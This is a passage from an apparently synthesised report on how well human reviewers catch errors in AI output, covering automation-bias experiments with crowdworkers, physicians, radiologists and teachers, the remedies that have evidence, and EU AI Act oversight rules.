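The savings can be large even if experts read many cases. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians about $9.17 per answer, while their most expensive judge cost about $0.12. For 10,000 answers, clinicians alone would cost $91,700. If the judge graded all of them and clinicians reread a fifth, the total would be about $19,500. Nearly all of that pays for the clinicians, so the savings depend on how well the judge selects the fifth they read. If it selects no better than chance, the clinicians will find only about a fifth of the bad answers.

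## What reviewers miss when they check AI output

Sending a doubtful output to an expert helps only if the expert notices what is wrong with it. Researchers test this by planting errors in AI output, or in material they present as AI output, and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. The crowdworkers had read three screens of instructions and seen two examples. *AI Output Quality Governance* (Sneider, 2026), a consultant's guide, calls them "trained reviewers" and places the experiment at the University of Mannheim, but the researchers work at LMU Munich and the University of Maryland.

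Each screen showed a table from a report and a claim about it, such as that the company's emissions from business travel and other indirect sources were 533 tonnes in 2020. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Each participant saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had a wrong figure.

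Participants judged about 67% of the figures correctly. That is not far above the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything.

Beck and colleagues divided the participants into eight groups to test three features of the task:

- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate tenth. It made no meaningful difference.
- Half saw three wrong figures at the start, and the others saw three right ones. This made no difference to their later judgements either.
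- Half had to type in the right number whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

The extra typing would therefore do harm mainly where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, as with prescriptions. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them, but they did not test this.

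People who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. The researchers only measured these attitudes, so it is unknown whether making reviewers more sceptical would have the same effect.

### The errors that people catch

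The kind of error affected detection rates far more than the bonus did. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a similar split among doctors in a trial at a children's emergency department. A language model drafted the discharge documents for 58 children, and doctors edited 48 of the drafts before signing them. They removed most statements that the records didn't support, but they usually missed abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

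| Error | Caught | Could software catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digits in an emissions figure | 82% | Yes, because the number isn't in the table |
| Right number, wrong year or category | about 77% | Often, by comparing the row and column headings |
| Figure that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | Only if someone has programmed the rule |
| Unsupported statement in a discharge draft | 18 of 22 (82%) | Sometimes, by comparing the draft with the record |
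| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 6 of 22 (27%) | Often, with a list of the hospital's abbreviations |

In the emissions task, people were best at finding wrong digits, the errors that software finds most easily. A program that searched the table for the stated number would catch nearly all of them, so a crowdworker adds little there. Human reviewers were most needed to catch broken rules, but most people missed those.

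The abbreviations don't fit this pattern. A list of abbreviations would probably catch many of the errors the doctors overlooked, except where an abbreviation has two meanings. Adding one seems more promising than telling doctors to read more carefully. The missed errors did little damage in this trial, since reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any final medical record. With only 22 errors of each kind, the doctors' true catch rate for abbreviations could be anywhere from about 11% to 50%.

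The 31% result may rest on a single difficult table, because the seven scored tables contained four errors, each of a different kind. On another table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants said so, because recognising it required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The participants seem to have lacked knowledge more than effort. An accountant who specialises in emissions might do much better, which is the main reason to have domain experts review such work.

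### Physicians given wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads physicians even though they have the relevant knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan in summer 2025, of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

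*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered only sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered some flawed ones. The second figure averages cases with sound and flawed recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both were offered sound recommendations, the second group's accuracy on the others was about 62%. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

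In the research review *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Sam Ashoo (2026) writes that the training in this trial made no difference. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows only that the course did not prevent the problem. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Other studies suggest that wrong AI advice can make medical decisions less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been at the start. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students either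 correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and the correct ones did not significantly improve them.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

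| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer an experienced reviewer. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents that used written descriptions instead of images, also found that more training gave strong protection against wrong suggestions.

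### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

These studies don't show whether people defer to AI in particular or would follow anyone's advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* They showed teachers in Greece (1,339 of them, according to Silicon Canals) a student's work with a suggested score that was deliberately wrong. They changed only the label, which told some teachers that the score came from an AI and others that it came from another teacher.

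The suggested score was always five out of ten. According to PsyPost, an objective checklist gave the work an eight in one version, so the five was too harsh, and a two in the other. The teachers then gave their own final grade. The researchers measured how far this was from the checklist's grade and called the difference the grading fairness gap. A teacher who raised the harsh five to a seven would leave a gap of one point.

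The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that, for harsh scores, the gap was 22% larger when the label named an AI. The label made no significant difference for lenient scores, so the headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is too broad. One possible explanation for the larger gap is that teachers assume a machine has no bad moods, but can easily imagine a colleague being unfairly strict.

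About 82% of the average gap with the AI's score would have been there with a colleague's score too, because a 22% increase would turn a 1-point gap into 1.22 points.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The teachers' extra deference to harsh AI grades is the most direct evidence of it here, because only the label differed. In a University of Washington hiring experiment (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose candidates on their own, but they followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time when those recommendations were severely biased. Deferring to a tool that is nearly always right can be sensible, but it becomes a bias when people keep deferring even though the information in front of them contradicts the tool.

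Fluent text may make this worse, since readers often take good writing as a sign of careful work. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written summaries of fabricated research persuaded acute care physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. Such a test would present the same false claim in good and clumsy prose.

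Errors in daily work are also much rarer than in experiments. The planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms, half of the affected group's cases in the Pakistani trial and 57% of the scored emissions figures. Suppose that one in 200 of the draft replies in the invented hospital is dangerous. At three minutes each, the pharmacist would read for about ten hours to find one, and nearly every reply would suggest that the assistant can be trusted. The experiments can't show how well reviewers stay attentive when errors are this rare, so catch rates in practice could be lower. Crowdworkers who started with three correct figures were no less careful afterwards, but three is a very short run.

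Time pressure is a likely cause of missed errors, but there is little evidence for it. The Pakistani trial's registration lists fatigue and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness among the suspected causes, but both groups had the same time limit, so comparing them can't show whether time pressure mattered. In the emissions experiment, slower participants were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. How hard the output is to check may matter more than how much time reviewers have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to confirm.

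**Anchoring** means staying too close to a starting point, whoever supplied it. It could explain most of the teachers' gap, since they also failed to fully correct a colleague's wrong score. Some may simply have disagreed with the checklist, though. With a written draft, the reviewer starts from what is on the page and has to work out what is missing without its help. Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which AI drafts of emergency discharge notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. Notes written by hand scored 4.03.

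### Which remedies have evidence

The best-supported remedy is a warning attached to the individual case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families.

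Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered a similar score by 14 points, so the warnings may recover about half of the loss, though the trials used different models. The new trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Models can also make the same mistake, as the Rwandan judges did, so a wrong recommendation could get a green light, which could make matters worse.

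According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

**Judging before seeing the output** should prevent anchoring, because the reviewer has no draft to start from. The hiring experiment gives indirect support, since people showed little bias without the AI's suggestions. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro also formed their own view first, and found more broken tasks than the AI agents did. Neither study compared judging first with judging afterwards. A pharmacist who wrote a full reply before opening each draft would save no time. It would be quicker to read the patient's question, note only whether it calls for urgent care, and then open the draft.

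Sneider recommends planting known errors every quarter to see whether reviewers catch them, a practice borrowed from auditing. The experiments use the same method, so it works as a measurement, but none of them tested whether it also makes reviewers more alert. The catch rate depends heavily on which errors are planted. The crowdworkers would have caught 82% of the errors in a test made up of wrong digits, but 31% in one made up of broken rules. Small tests are as imprecise for people as for model judges. Someone also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

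Routing by risk means reserving the closest review for outputs that could do the most harm. Sneider proposes no routine human review for outputs such as meeting summaries, partial review for invoices, and full human control of documents such as compliance filings. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but the proposal is based on reasoning rather than a trial. The traffic-light trial supports the related idea of directing attention to outputs that are likely to be wrong. Both approaches depend on sorting outputs accurately. At Penda's clinics, about a third of the visits that AI Consult left green for treatment still contained a treatment error.

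Limiting how many outputs each person reviews would guarantee them enough time. At three minutes per reply, one pharmacist can read at most 160 in an eight-hour day without a break, so a pharmacist expected to approve 400 can't review them all properly. But having enough time doesn't ensure attention. The crowdworkers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. Sneider relays a law firm's advice to track review times and flag cases such as a 20-page document approved in 90 seconds. That would catch reviewers who didn't read the document, but not those who read it and missed the error.

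### Rules that rely on human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone seems a weak safeguard, since the physicians who had studied how to evaluate AI output still followed bad advice.

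These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and grading students, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that worked on the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

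Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 31% of the errors, two would catch 52% (1 − 0.69² ≈ 0.52). The gain would be smaller if both lacked the same knowledge and so missed the same errors, as the crowdworkers seem to have done.

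McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the person overseeing an AI needs "a real job". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar case, based on four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. It proposes designing the work so that overseers stay motivated and feel in control, but the workshops did not measure whether this helps them catch errors.

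The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and for any harm that results. The policy accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, but it still requires them to justify their decisions. Courts similarly hold lawyers responsible for filing false citations.

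Under this rule, a patient knows who is responsible, and a doctor has a strong reason to refuse a tool that can't be trusted. The £0.75 bonus in the emissions experiment failed, but that is weak evidence against the rule, because keeping a medical licence is a much stronger incentive.

Even a highly motivated doctor may lack the means to find an error. Ashoo divides the checking into three steps, which are confirming that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last can require a doctor to redo the reasoning that the AI was supposed to spare them. The sentence Ashoo quotes makes only the physician responsible, although hospitals choose the software, set the number of drafts each doctor must review, and could test how many planted errors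 reviewers miss.
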